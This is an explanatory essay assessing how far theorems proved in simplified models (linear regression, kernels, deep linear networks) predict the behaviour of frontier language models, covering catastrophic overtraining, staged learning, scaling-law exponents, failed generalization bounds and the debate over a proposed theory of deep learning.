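# How much should alignment researchers trust toy-model theorems about frontier systems?

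## What a toy-model theorem is and how it can be tested

A toy-model theorem is a result proved in a model simple enough to solve, such as linear regression, and then used as evidence about much larger systems. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and many of their questions concern frontier systems, the most capable models of the leading companies. These systems are hard to study directly because a training run costs too much to repeat for an experiment, and nobody can derive from first principles what the finished model will do. Researchers therefore often prove that a phenomenon occurs in a simplified model and draw lessons about large language models.

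One example concerns whether a language model can train for too long. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, often to make it a helpful assistant that follows instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took published snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned them on the same data. Before fine-tuning, the snapshot trained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3 percent worse at following instructions and about 2 percent worse on standard reasoning and question-answering tests. They named this effect catastrophic overtraining.

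To explain it, Springer and colleagues proved a theorem about linear regression. They represent a language model as a product of two matrices, W₁W₂, which learns to reproduce a linear map from inputs to outputs. Each singular value of the map measures how strongly it stretches inputs along one direction. Earlier work had shown that the two-matrix network learns these values one after another, starting with the largest, so it learns more directions the longer it is pre-trained. Fine-tuning then trains the network on a second map with the same directions but different singular values. During fine-tuning, the network's singular values move toward the new ones in the directions it has already learned and stay at zero in the rest.

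Suppose a direction has the value s in pre-training and t in fine-tuning. Learning it lowered the pre-training error by s², and fine-tuning raises that error again by about (t − s)². Once t exceeds 2s, the network would have done better on the pre-training task if it had never learned the direction. More generally, the theorem shows that if the fine-tuning values exceed the pre-training values by a large enough factor from some point in the list onward, and nothing restrains the fine-tuning, then every further direction learned in pre-training makes the fine-tuned network worse at the pre-training task. Springer and colleagues call the harm "inevitable" in this setting. They conclude from the theory and experiments together that developers should reassess how they design pre-training.

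How much a proof about matrices supports a recommendation about language models depends on what the matrices and the models have in common.

### The model classes

Linear regression with many features is the plainest stand-in. Each of n examples has an input x with p entries, or features, and an output y = x·β + noise, and the task is to estimate β. When p exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors b typically fit the examples exactly, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. A ridge penalty supplies one. It selects the b that minimizes

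(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·b)² + λ‖b‖²,

where a larger λ pulls the coefficients harder toward zero. As λ shrinks to nothing, the solution approaches the smallest b among those that fit the data best. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind the training of neural networks, ends at the same b if it starts from zero, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) note in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. The model thus keeps two traits of large networks: more parameters than examples, and a training method that settles on one solution among many. It has no layers, and its features come ready-made.

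Plain regression has a further defect, which Mei and Montanari (2019) point out in *The generalization error of random features regression*. The number of parameters equals the number of input dimensions, so nobody can vary one without the other. They study instead the random-feature model,

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

which is a network with one hidden layer. Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function, the hidden weights wᵢ are random and stay frozen, and ridge regression fits only the output weights aᵢ. Adding hidden units now adds parameters without changing the data. The model is nonlinear in its inputs, as real networks are, but no hidden unit ever adapts to the task. Mei and Montanari also assume that the inputs lie uniformly at random on a high-dimensional sphere. They solve for the test error in a limit where the numbers of hidden units, examples and input dimensions all grow in fixed proportion.

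Kernel regression predicts from a fixed measure of similarity K(x, x′) between inputs:

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with c = (K + λI)⁻¹y,

where the K in the second formula stands for the table of similarities among the training examples. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, lay out how this connects to the models above. If K(x, x′) is the inner product of two feature vectors, kernel regression gives exactly the same predictions as ridge regression on those features. A random-feature model with more and more hidden units approaches kernel regression with one particular kernel.

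A deep linear network gives up nonlinearity and keeps the layers. With three layers it reads

f(x) = W₃W₂W₁x.

The product of the matrices is a single matrix, so the network can represent only linear maps. But the error depends on products of weights, which complicates training. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen, 2024) stresses that the training problem is still highly non-convex, with many minima and saddle points, and uses the model as a stand-in for practical deep learning for that reason. The two-matrix network in the overtraining theorem is a deep linear network. Proofs about such networks usually assume gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

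The linearized network is the class with the closest formal tie to real networks. It replaces a network f with weights θ by its first-order expansion around the initial weights θ₀:

f(x;θ₀) + ∇f(x;θ₀)·(θ−θ₀).

This function is linear in the weights but nonlinear in the input x. Training it with squared error is linear regression with the gradient ∇f(x;θ₀) as the features. The corresponding kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x;θ₀)·∇f(x′;θ₀), is the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

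The expansion is accurate when the weights hardly need to move. A very wide network can fit the data with a tiny change to each weight, because each output depends on so many weights. The tutorial *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* gives a simple ratio for measuring this: the initial error times the size of the network's second derivatives, divided by the square of the size of its first derivatives. When the ratio is small, the network reaches its targets before its gradient changes noticeably. For a network with one hidden layer of width m and a standard initialization, the ratio falls in proportion to 1/m.

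The classes differ from a real network, and from one another, in four respects:

| Model class | Depth | Features | Usual data | Usual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with many features | None | Come with the data | Random vectors with a chosen covariance | Exact least-squares or ridge solution |
| Random-feature model | One hidden layer, frozen | Random and fixed | Random points on a sphere | Exact ridge solution for the last layer |
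| Kernel regression | Only through the choice of kernel | Fixed by the kernel | Random points, sometimes real data | Exact ridge solution |
| Deep linear network | Two or more layers | Change in training, but stay linear | Gaussian inputs, linear target | Gradient flow |
| Linearized network | That of the original network, at its initial weights | Fixed gradients | As for kernel regression | Gradient flow or very small steps |

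### Lazy and rich training

Most of the "Features" column is based on the distinction between lazy training, in which a network's internal features barely change, and rich training, in which they change substantially. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives an exact definition for deep linear networks, where training is lazy if the NTK stays constant and rich if it does not. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, treats the two as ends of a single scale, which is the size of the updates to the hidden representations. That size is the only free choice left once a wide network is required to train stably and every layer is required to contribute.

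The same network can train at the lazy end or the rich end, depending on how its output is scaled. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the hidden weights grew and clustered around the three directions of the smaller network. When it was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly changed, although the error still fell. Random-feature models, kernel regression and linearized networks are lazy by construction, whereas deep linear networks can train either way. Karkada expects the rich end to describe practical networks better. This is less clear for fine-tuning, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to their linear approximation during fine-tuning.

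### The gaps between a theorem and a frontier system

A toy-model theorem always holds in the model it was proved for. It may not hold for a frontier system, because the two systems differ in architecture, data, training procedure, scale and the quantity measured. Researchers sometimes try explicitly to bridge the first three differences, which correspond to components that Simon and colleagues use to describe any deep learning system.

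Hastie and colleagues connect their theorems to real architectures and data in two steps. The first is linearization. If training moves the weights only slightly, a linearized network can replace the real one, whatever its architecture. The second is a hypothesis called universality, which says that the error of ridge regression stays the same if Gaussian random vectors with the same covariance replace the network's complicated gradient features. Together, these steps reduce the neural network to linear regression with Gaussian features, where the theorems apply. Mathematicians have proved the first step under conditions that amount to lazy training. They have confirmed the second in a number of examples, but Hastie and colleagues do not expect it to hold for every distribution of data. Hastie and colleagues also warn that the features in their models are "not learned, but observed", and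 that learning them could change the results.

Few papers connect their toy model to real systems this explicitly. The overtraining theorem doesn't connect its architecture or data to those of a language model. Its inputs are Gaussian, its network is linear and has no attention layers, and it assumes that pre-training and fine-tuning share the same directions. Web text and chat transcripts have no obvious list of singular values to compare.

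The gap in training procedure is easy to overlook, but later experiments revealed it in this case. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps. Developers usually lower it during pre-training. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the sharpness of a network (how strongly the error curves around the current weights) tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, so lowering the learning rate allows sharpness to rise further. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, whose developers had kept the learning rate constant until a final phase. Sharpness stayed flat through the constant phase and surged when the rate dropped. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from fine-tuning rose abruptly at the same point.

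This cause could not have appeared in the theorem, because its pre-training follows gradient flow, which has no step size to lower. The omission comes from the idealized training, not from linear networks as such. In another linear toy model, trained with finite steps, Rofin and colleagues found that larger steps in fine-tuning erased more of the pre-trained features. They do not claim to have entirely replaced the original explanation. Their evidence for the link between learning rate and sharpness is partly correlational, and they write that the token budget is not the driver "alone". Springer and colleagues had noticed that the OLMo snapshots differed in learning rate as well as in tokens. To remove the confound, they trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule ending at zero, and the harm still grew with the amount of pre-training.

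The degradation from overtraining also depends on how a model moves from pre-training to fine-tuning. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual abrupt switch with a gradual blend from the pre-training objective into the instruction-tuning objective. The gradual blend reduced the degradation, as did mixing a fixed share of pre-training examples into the fine-tuning data. A developer who cut pre-training short because of the theorem might therefore have given up a better base model when changing the fine-tuning would have helped.

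Nearly every experiment in this field uses models much smaller than the systems that alignment researchers worry about. Springer and colleagues saw overtraining in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo beyond roughly 2.5 trillion tokens, but not in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion. The larger models may reach the turning point later, or not at all under ordinary fine-tuning. We can't tell which from the theorem, because it doesn't show how to convert matrix dimensions and singular values to parameters and tokens.

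The last gap is in what is measured. The theorem is about squared error on the pre-training task, while the OLMo experiments scored instruction following and multiple-choice accuracy. In alignment this gap is often even wider. A proof typically describes an average error, but the researcher wants to know how a model behaves, for instance whether it deceives its users or follows its instructions in situations its training didn't cover.

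### Five grades

Whether a theorem crossed these gaps is partly a matter of record, since large models have now existed long enough to compare with many of the claims. Five grades describe the possible outcomes:

- Predicted: the theorem came before the observation in large models, and large models then behaved as it implied.
- Explained afterwards: the observation in large models came first, and the theorem reproduces it in a simpler setting.
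- Missed: large models show something that the model class cannot show.
- Contradicted: the conclusion, applied as the theorem's authors or users applied it, proved false.
- Untested: nobody has made a comparison that would support any of the other grades.

A theorist who already knows a result can choose assumptions that produce it, so it matters whether the theorem or the result came first. An explanation after the fact may still be correct, and it may identify a mechanism that experiments can check. But it gives less reason than a successful prediction would to trust similar theorems before they are tested.

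When a toy model misses a phenomenon, the limitation is in the model class, and the theorem still holds. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) gives an example in which networks judge whether two symbols are the same or different. Networks in rich training can solve this task with hidden weights arranged in parallel and opposed pairs, a structure that amounts to a concept of sameness. A lazy network cannot form that structure because its hidden weights stay near their random starting point, so it can only rely on statistical associations, which take far more data to learn. These networks are small, so the result doesn't establish what holds for large ones, but it shows why no theorem about lazy training could have predicted this structure.

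Whether a theorem counts as "contradicted" depends on what people used it to claim about large models. Those claims can turn out to be false even though a theorem with a valid proof cannot. Two authors with the same mathematics may therefore get different grades if one makes bolder claims. If large models fail to show a phenomenon that nobody said they would show, the theorem is not contradicted.

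A grade also needs two qualifications. One is whether the match is qualitative or numerical. Qualitative agreement means that the curve has the right shape, such as performance improving and then worsening. Numerical agreement means that the theory correctly predicts where the curve turns or how high it is, which far fewer rival explanations could do by accident. The overtraining paper contains a formula that could in principle meet this standard. If one adds random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning them, the toy network's performance begins to worsen at the first direction whose singular value falls below 2dγ², where d is the dimension and γ² is the variance of the noise. Springer and colleagues found the corresponding shape in language models, an error that falls and then rises with the amount of pre-training, but they did not use the formula to predict the token count at which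 the error starts to rise.

A theorem's numerical predictions must also be checked against the system it is meant to explain. Mei and Montanari's formula for test error closely fits their simulations, which are of the random-feature model itself. This fit confirms that the limit in the proof describes finite cases well, but it doesn't test whether the formula describes trained networks.

The other qualification is the size of the tested models. Research on training dynamics relies on intermediate snapshots, which the companies behind frontier systems seldom release. The models used in the work on overtraining had at most 8 billion parameters. Rofin and colleagues defend their use of models with mostly 1 to 3 billion parameters by arguing that forgetting and overtraining already occur at that size. That is a sound reason to study the mechanism in small models, but it does not establish that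 the effect is as strong in a system hundreds of times larger, which has also gone through reinforcement learning and other stages that the theorem leaves out.

By these standards, the overtraining theorem counts as "explained afterwards" for research-size language models. The match is qualitative, and one contributing cause is something the proof could not have included. The theorem remains untested for frontier systems.

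## Why some researchers trust solvable models

In an April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues predicted that deep learning will get a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe mathematically how training changes a network's weights, so that one could calculate what the network will learn and how well it will perform. The paper drew critical reviews, but it is the fullest statement of why a theorist might learn something about large networks by studying deep linear networks and kernel regression.

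Researchers who trust solvable models take physics as their example. Physicists can solve the hydrogen atom exactly because it has only one electron. They can't do this for iron, but they still use the orbitals they found in hydrogen to understand heavier atoms. The harmonic oscillator, a mass on an ideal spring, is useful because almost any system behaves roughly like one when nudged slightly from a stable resting point. Simon and colleagues expect solvable networks to be useful in a similar way, by revealing "phenomena and mechanisms to look for" in realistic ones. They add that a complete theory of deep learning would have to give the right answers in the simple settings too.

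The two physical examples justify different amounts of trust. Physicists know that the oscillator is a good approximation when the displacement is small. Theorists have a comparable test for the linearized network, because they can calculate how far its gradients will change in training. Researchers have no similar test for how closely a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, resembles a deep linear network. The deep linear network is more like hydrogen, a source of ideas that experiments then have to check.

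### Five kinds of evidence

Besides solvable models, the evidence for learning mechanics includes work that simplifies networks by letting some quantity grow without bound. The ideal gas law is exact only for infinitely many particles, yet it describes the air in a room, and a very wide network may likewise behave almost like an infinitely wide one. Simon and colleagues' Discretization Hypothesis holds that a practical network approximates an ideal infinite one, much as a computer simulates a fluid on a finite grid. Nobody has proved the hypothesis, but they say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can deliver.

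The other three kinds of evidence come from studying real networks. Some measurements follow simple laws. For example, sharpness tends to settle near 2/η, which experimenters noticed before theorists explained it. Theorists have also worked out how to scale some hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) so that developers can tune them on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Finally, different networks often end up alike. Two image generators with different architectures, for example, can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. This last finding matters most for toy models because a behavior that survives a change of architecture probably doesn't depend on the architecture's details, so a simple model has a better chance of reproducing it.

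Simon and colleagues also want learning mechanics to predict the typical error on new data as a number, which an experiment can contradict. Learning theorists traditionally sought generalization bounds, which guarantee that the error will, with high probability, stay below some ceiling, whatever distribution the data come from. Because that ceiling has to cover the worst case, it is high, and large networks usually do much better. Theorists already have formulas that predict the typical error for kernel regression, and the predictions match the measured errors.

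This preference is a drawback for alignment, because researchers can learn little about rare failures from an average. In an interview for Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon himself described safety as "the one setting where we would most like to have guarantees".

### Learning one mode at a time

The standard success story is a 2014 calculation by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli. It concerns how a deep linear network learns the strongest directions of its task first, which is the behavior the overtraining theorem relies on.

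Take a two-layer network, f(x) = W₂W₁x, and train it by gradient flow on squared error. Assume that the inputs are whitened, which means that their features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Everything the network can learn is then contained in the correlations between inputs and outputs. The matrix of these correlations splits into singular modes, each of which pairs an input direction with an output direction and has a singular value s. Assume also that the initial weights already line up with these directions and that both layers start with equal strength in each. The modes then never interact, and each has its own equation. If a(t) is the strength the network has given to a mode by time t, then, in suitable units of time,

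da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The factor (s − a) slows learning as the mode approaches its target. The factor a appears because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weight, so when both weights are tiny, neither moves much. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

where a₀ is the starting strength. The mode is half learned at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), which comes sooner for larger s.

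Suppose a task has two modes, with strengths s = 3 and s = 1, and both start at 0.001. The stronger mode is half learned at t = 1.33 and 99 percent learned at t = 2.10, when the weaker mode has reached only 6 percent of its target. The weaker mode is half learned at t = 3.45 and 99 percent learned at t = 5.75. The total squared error therefore falls in two steps, first from about 10 to 0.9 by t = 2, and later toward zero. Smaller starting values separate the steps further. If both modes start at one millionth, the weaker is still below 0.1 percent of its target when the stronger reaches 99 percent.

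Depth produces the stages. In a one-layer network trained on the same data, the equation is da/dt = s − a, and if both modes start near zero, they are half learned at the same moment, t = 0.69. The one-layer and two-layer networks can represent exactly the same functions, so comparing what they can compute would not have revealed this difference. Simon and colleagues list several things that strengthen the bias toward large modes, including smaller initial weights, more layers and noisier training.

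### Stages in nonlinear networks

Proofs of staged learning apply only to networks much simpler than language models. Theorists call the pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics because during each plateau the network stays near a saddle point, where the error surface is flat but not at a minimum. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), they have proved it for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, but have not proved it for the whole training of deeper networks.

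Theorists have also found stages of learning in simplified models of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates the words in a text to one another. In the model in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), the attention heads, which work in parallel, become active one at a time. Each learns the most prominent feature not yet learned, and the error drops in steps. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) derives a similar sequence for attention models with small initial weights.

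The broadest evidence from real language models is observational. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, built on three architectures. All the models went through the same phases, in which their predictions followed the statistics of longer and longer word sequences.

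Language models learn simple patterns before complex ones, at least up to 12 billion parameters, but it is less clear that they do so for the same reason as the linear network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns happen to be simple. The linear network is compatible with this, since it learns modes in an order set by the strength of a correlation in the data, not by any separate measure of simplicity.

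A sudden drop in error doesn't show what caused it, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes experiments in which many attention heads changed gradually but their combined effect looked abrupt. It concludes that the link between attention heads specializing and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is not yet fully established in realistic transformers. The linear network correctly predicts the broad order of learning, but nobody has used its equation to calculate when a language model will learn something.

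### What theory could do for safety

Simon and colleagues expect that governments will need to regulate AI in some form, and argue that this is difficult when nobody can describe the technology clearly. In the Imbue interview, Kunin, the other lead author, compares networks with bridges. An engineer designs the bridge itself and can work out when it might fall. The designer of a network chooses only the data, the architecture and the training method, and training produces the rest. A theory would connect those choices to the trained network.

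Simon and colleagues' most specific proposal is to work out, from the training process and the data, when the assumptions of mechanistic interpretability hold. Researchers in that field try to reverse-engineer trained networks by finding the internal features and circuits that produce their behavior. They often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, or that a circuit sits in an identifiable part of the network. A developer who searches a model for signs of deception and finds none needs to know whether a deceptive mechanism would take the form that the search assumes. For now the proposal is a hope, and Simon and colleagues describe no case in which a theorem has validated a safety tool.

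### Replies to skeptics

One objection is that competent people have tried for decades to develop a theory of deep learning and still don't have one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, so theorists now have far more to observe and can check their ideas quickly. Some of the regularities they want to explain appeared only with the largest models. The field has also grown, and most major sciences took several decades to develop. Simon adds in the Imbue interview that earlier theorists wanted a different kind of result, a self-contained guarantee that avoided the messy details of training and data. These are good reasons not to read much into past failure, but they are not evidence that the new approach will succeed.

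They concede more to the objection that the theory studies objects that are too primitive. Linearized networks have fixed features and so often overestimate how much data a real network needs, and no unified solvable model is nonlinear in both its inputs and its weights. They expect building up to language models to be "a heavy lift". In the meantime, they hope for "local theories" that explain one part of a system and are useful without the rest. Their examples include rules for scaling hyperparameters, new optimizers, and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's outputs back to its training data. These are real uses, but none is a way to predict whether a model will follow its instructions.

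Others object that equations about weights are too low-level to show how a model behaves, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues answer that the study of networks needs a physics (learning mechanics), a biology (mechanistic interpretability) and a psychology, which would cover a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They place learning mechanics, their own program, farthest from psychology and rely on interpretability to connect the two. On this account, a theorem about training bears on goals and behavior only through interpretability, which they describe as still largely qualitative.

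They also consider the possibility that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. They reply that people will have to oversee those systems unless we trust the systems to police themselves, and that a theory humans can read gives the overseers "a foot in the door".

### The missing exponents

The most important concession concerns neural scaling laws. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. When data are the limiting factor, the loss falls with the number of training tokens P roughly as

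L(P) − L∞ ∝ P^(−α),

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of data removes. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of computation. The exponent α determines how much more data will help. At α = 0.185, for example, ten times the data removes about 35 percent of the loss above the floor. Simon and colleagues regard predicting such exponents from first principles as a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws, and they write that no theory can yet do it robustly across realistic settings.

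The closest attempt is that of Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They reason that a model can use a token n places back only if it has seen enough text for the correlation at that distance to stand out from sampling noise. The correlation weakens with distance as n^(−β), and the noise shrinks with data as P^(−1/2). Setting the two equal gives the longest usable distance, which grows as P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token, meanwhile, approaches its floor as n^(−γ) when the model can use n earlier tokens. Combining the two gives

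α = γ/(2β).

On TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give a predicted α of 0.185. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141. Transformers were then trained on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error over most of the fitted range on TinyStories and all of it on WikiText.

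This numerical agreement did not require adjusting any constant to fit the scaling curve, but it has limits. Cagnetta and colleagues could not count long word sequences directly, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, though models of different architectures gave consistent values. The formula applies only when training is limited by data. Their models also used contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas frontier systems train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

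The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, so toy models of the network, such as kernel regression and the random-feature model, would probably give the wrong exponent. A toy model of the data was more useful here, since the idea of a usable distance that grows with data came from earlier work on artificial grammars.

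Exact results remain further from practice. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, reports that rigorous analyses of scaling laws have progressed from linear regression to shallow networks that learn features, but that none covers transformers or attention. Enoch and Dohmatob's *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) derives curves that closely match experiments on two collections of real text, but its model predicts each token only from the one before it.

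Researchers disagree about whether the exponents come from power laws in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained models on synthetic sequences such as random walks on graphs, and the loss followed a power law even when the data had no explicit one. The formula γ/(2β) requires two power laws in the data, so it can't explain scaling in general, even if it is correct for language.

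## Why others think the theorems tell us little

Long before anyone proposed learning mechanics, theorists tried to explain why neural networks generalize, or do well on examples outside their training data. They relied on generalization bounds, which are worst-case limits on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. Learning mechanics would replace these guarantees with predictions of typical error. A bound usually depends on how many different functions the model could represent, because a model that can fit anything will also fit chance patterns in its training data. Networks with millions of parameters looked far too flexible by this measure, so theorists searched for another measure that would show they were simple.

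Skeptics take the failure of that search as a precedent. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, LawrenceC (2026) mainly blames one experiment for ending the optimism of the time. LawrenceC is the username of an AI researcher on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection with 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one. They left the networks, the training algorithm and its settings unchanged. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million parameters, still learned the assigned labels of all the training images. On test images it scored 9.8 percent, no better than guessing. With the true labels and no regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting),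 the same network also fit its training set perfectly, but it scored 85.8 percent on test images. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95 percent of more than a million random labels in 1,000 classes.

A bound that depends only on the network and the training algorithm must put the same ceiling on the gap between training and test accuracy in both CIFAR10 runs. With random labels, the gap was about 90 percentage points, so the ceiling must be at least that high. That makes it nearly uninformative about the run with true labels, where the gap was about 14 points.

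The standard measures of complexity all fail in this way. One of them, Rademacher complexity, is almost a description of the experiment:

R = E[ maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

Here a coin flip sets each σᵢ to +1 or −1, and h ranges over the functions the network can represent. R is therefore the network's average success at fitting random labels, and if the network can fit any labels, R is 1, its maximum. Another measure, uniform stability, is how much the trained model can change when one training example changes. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the two runs either.

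Regularization did not explain the difference. Adding two common forms raised Inception's test score only from 85.8 to 89.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues also found the puzzle in a much simpler model. A kernel method with no regularization fit every training label in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and misclassified only 1.2 percent of test digits. This method picks the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit the data, but that does not seem to explain its success. When they preprocessed the images, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved.

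### Bounds that grow with the data

A bound could still depend on the trained weights, which do differ between true and random labels. Theorists soon proved several such bounds. Each is roughly the product of how strongly each layer can stretch its input and how far the weights moved in training, divided by the margin (how decisively the network classifies its training examples) and by √m, where m is the number of those examples.

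Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how these generalization bounds change as the number of training examples, m, grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until each classified 99 percent of its training examples by a wide margin. The test error fell as m^(−0.43), while the bounds rose as m^0.68 because the weights grew with the amount of data. Ten times the data cut the test error by about 63 percent but raised the bounds almost fivefold. The bounds scaled better with m when training used larger batches.

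They then proved, in a toy model, that no refinement of uniform convergence would have helped. This method requires that, for nearly every possible dataset, every classifier under consideration have an error on that dataset close to its true error.

In the toy model, each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise z consists of D random Gaussian numbers, each with variance 32/D, and D is much larger than m. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which sums the training inputs multiplied by their labels. Its weights are then 2mu on the signal and Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ on the noise. Multiply its output by the correct label, so that a positive number means a correct answer, and the result is approximately:

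| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier does well on new examples because their noise is unrelated to the noise it has memorized. But if the sign of the noise in every training example is flipped, it misclassifies all of them. Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, this reversed dataset was as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound may leave out a small fraction of possible datasets, but it must leave out the same ones for every classifier, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that these can't include every reversed dataset. So the bound must cover a classifier with a true error of at most ε and an error of 100 percent on some dataset, which means it can't be lower than 1 − ε. This holds even for a bound that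 covers only the classifiers that training produces, all of which do well on new examples.

A network trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, behaved the same way. Its test error fell as the training set grew. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point onto the other sphere and swapped its label, and the network got every one wrong. The boundary it had learned lay between the spheres in most places but bulged around each training point.

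Their proof covers bounds on the absolute difference between the two errors. It leaves open one-sided bounds, training with explicit regularization, and methods other than uniform convergence. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) shows that research on bounds that depend on the data continues. LawrenceC's sequel, *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, reports that one-sided bounds have had little practical success and that nobody has yet explained generalization in the way the two papers require. Andrew Gordon Wilson gives a more optimistic account, arguing that a larger network can also have a stronger preference for simple solutions.

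This history is weaker evidence against toy-model theorems than it may appear. The failed bounds were correct and applied to real networks, not simplified ones, but they were too loose to be informative. Nagarajan and Kolter's own proof is a toy-model theorem, and they checked it on a trained network. The history does show that theorists can produce correct and sophisticated mathematics for years without explaining what they set out to explain.

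### Objections to learning mechanics

In *Quick Paper Review* (April 2026), LawrenceC finds that the learning mechanics paper by Simon and colleagues makes a stronger case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful, and is not convinced by the claim in the paper's title. LawrenceC writes that the main use of the research so far has been to produce more research that can "retrodict known empirical phenomena". Most of its successes would count as "explained afterwards" on the five-grade scale. The scaling exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues calculated from the statistics of text are a partial exception.

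The review also reports that deep learning engineers have not found these theories useful for large language models. It makes an exception for hyperparameter scaling rules, but adds that people can also find such rules by experiment or with a very simple model. This evidence is informal, because LawrenceC doesn't say how many engineers were asked or where they work.

The most important objection for alignment is that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify which algorithms a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit one. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that model, and typical behavior across many networks is a poor substitute. Simon and colleagues don't really dispute this, since they leave identifying a network's algorithms to mechanistic interpretability.

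### The sun and a partial retraction

Dmitry Vaintrob defended theory in a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. He compared theorists to physicists before the Second World War who wanted to know whether the sun would destroy the earth. They understood hydrogen and a few limiting cases, and had some puzzling spectra, but none of this explained the sun. A critic could have concluded that they were on the wrong track, yet work on these fragments led to the physics they needed.

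LawrenceC replied that the physicists had much more than fragments. By the 1920s they knew that the sun contained hydrogen and helium, and that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7 percent more than one helium nucleus, which suggested where the sun's energy came from. Deep learning theory has regularities such as scaling laws, but no comparable account of how training produces a capable system. LawrenceC thought Lord Kelvin was a closer parallel. In the nineteenth century Kelvin calculated that the sun was roughly 20 million years old, which was far too young. He didn't know about radioactivity or relativity, so more work in classical mechanics would not have corrected his estimate. LawrenceC favors more research on theory, but wants proponents of any new approach to name the insight that sets it apart from the old one, or to produce interesting experimental results.

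A few days after the review, LawrenceC decided that it had been too harsh. Vaintrob's comment had led LawrenceC to talk with him and Kaarel Hänni, another theorist, and to reread the literature. Mean-field theory changed LawrenceC's mind. It studies infinitely wide networks that, unlike linearized networks, still learn features. LawrenceC had credited the method for transferring hyperparameters to one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang, but now saw that it had grown out of years of earlier work by others. At least one tradition in deep learning theory had therefore made cumulative progress, with predictions that later held up in practice.

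This weakens the complaint that theory only explains what people already know. It doesn't affect the objection about scope, and LawrenceC still thought that mean-field theory leaves the puzzles of 2016 and 2019 unsolved.

### A theory of data

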